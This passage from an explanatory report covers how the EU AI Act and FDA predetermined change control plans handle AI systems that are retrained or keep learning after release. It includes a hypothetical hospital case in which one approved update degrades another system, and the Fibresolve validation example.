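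It is therefore too early to know how well Article 15(4) works. It sets no numerical limit on bias or drift, and its passage on learning systems addresses biased outputs rather than forgetting or overfitting. The rest of the article more broadly requires suitable accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these requirements and possible difficulties in applying them. Providers must also monitor their systems after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

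The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that come from continued learning if the provider described and assessed them in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, says that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It finds the line between a routine update and a substantial modification unclear. For example, a recruitment tool retrained each year on the latest applications might become slightly less accurate for one group of people. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the law doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes.

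An approved update to one system can make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the alarms on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate. But it now rates some patients as low risk instead of high, so their alarms sound only after they have deteriorated further. The alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it, and a check that tests each system separately would miss the problem.

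### Change plans for medical devices

American regulators have more practical experience. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. In 2019 the agency proposed predetermined change control plans for AI. In its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again each time. Other changes may still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

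*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

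The fixed targets would stop the overall scores from falling below the original standard over many updates. The comparison for particular groups protects less, because each update is compared only with the previous version, and small losses could add up. Fibresolve was a "locked" model, which didn't learn between updates, so the example shows that a plan can manage planned retraining but doesn't show that it can manage continuous learning.

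In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) doubt that such plans can be extended much further. They support a proposal to add change plans to European medical device law, but point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. It can cover regular retraining on new scans, but not a diagnostic model that keeps adapting to whatever data it receives. The researchers, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, also say the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that don't change at all. Such models can't drift through learning, but they go out of date as patients and equipment change.

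Few manufacturers have taken up the American option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a study by Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI devices had no change plan and called this a "missed opportunity". As a result, there are few updates from which to judge the plans. Low use doesn't show that they are unsafe or ineffective, since some manufacturers may have had no changes in mind.
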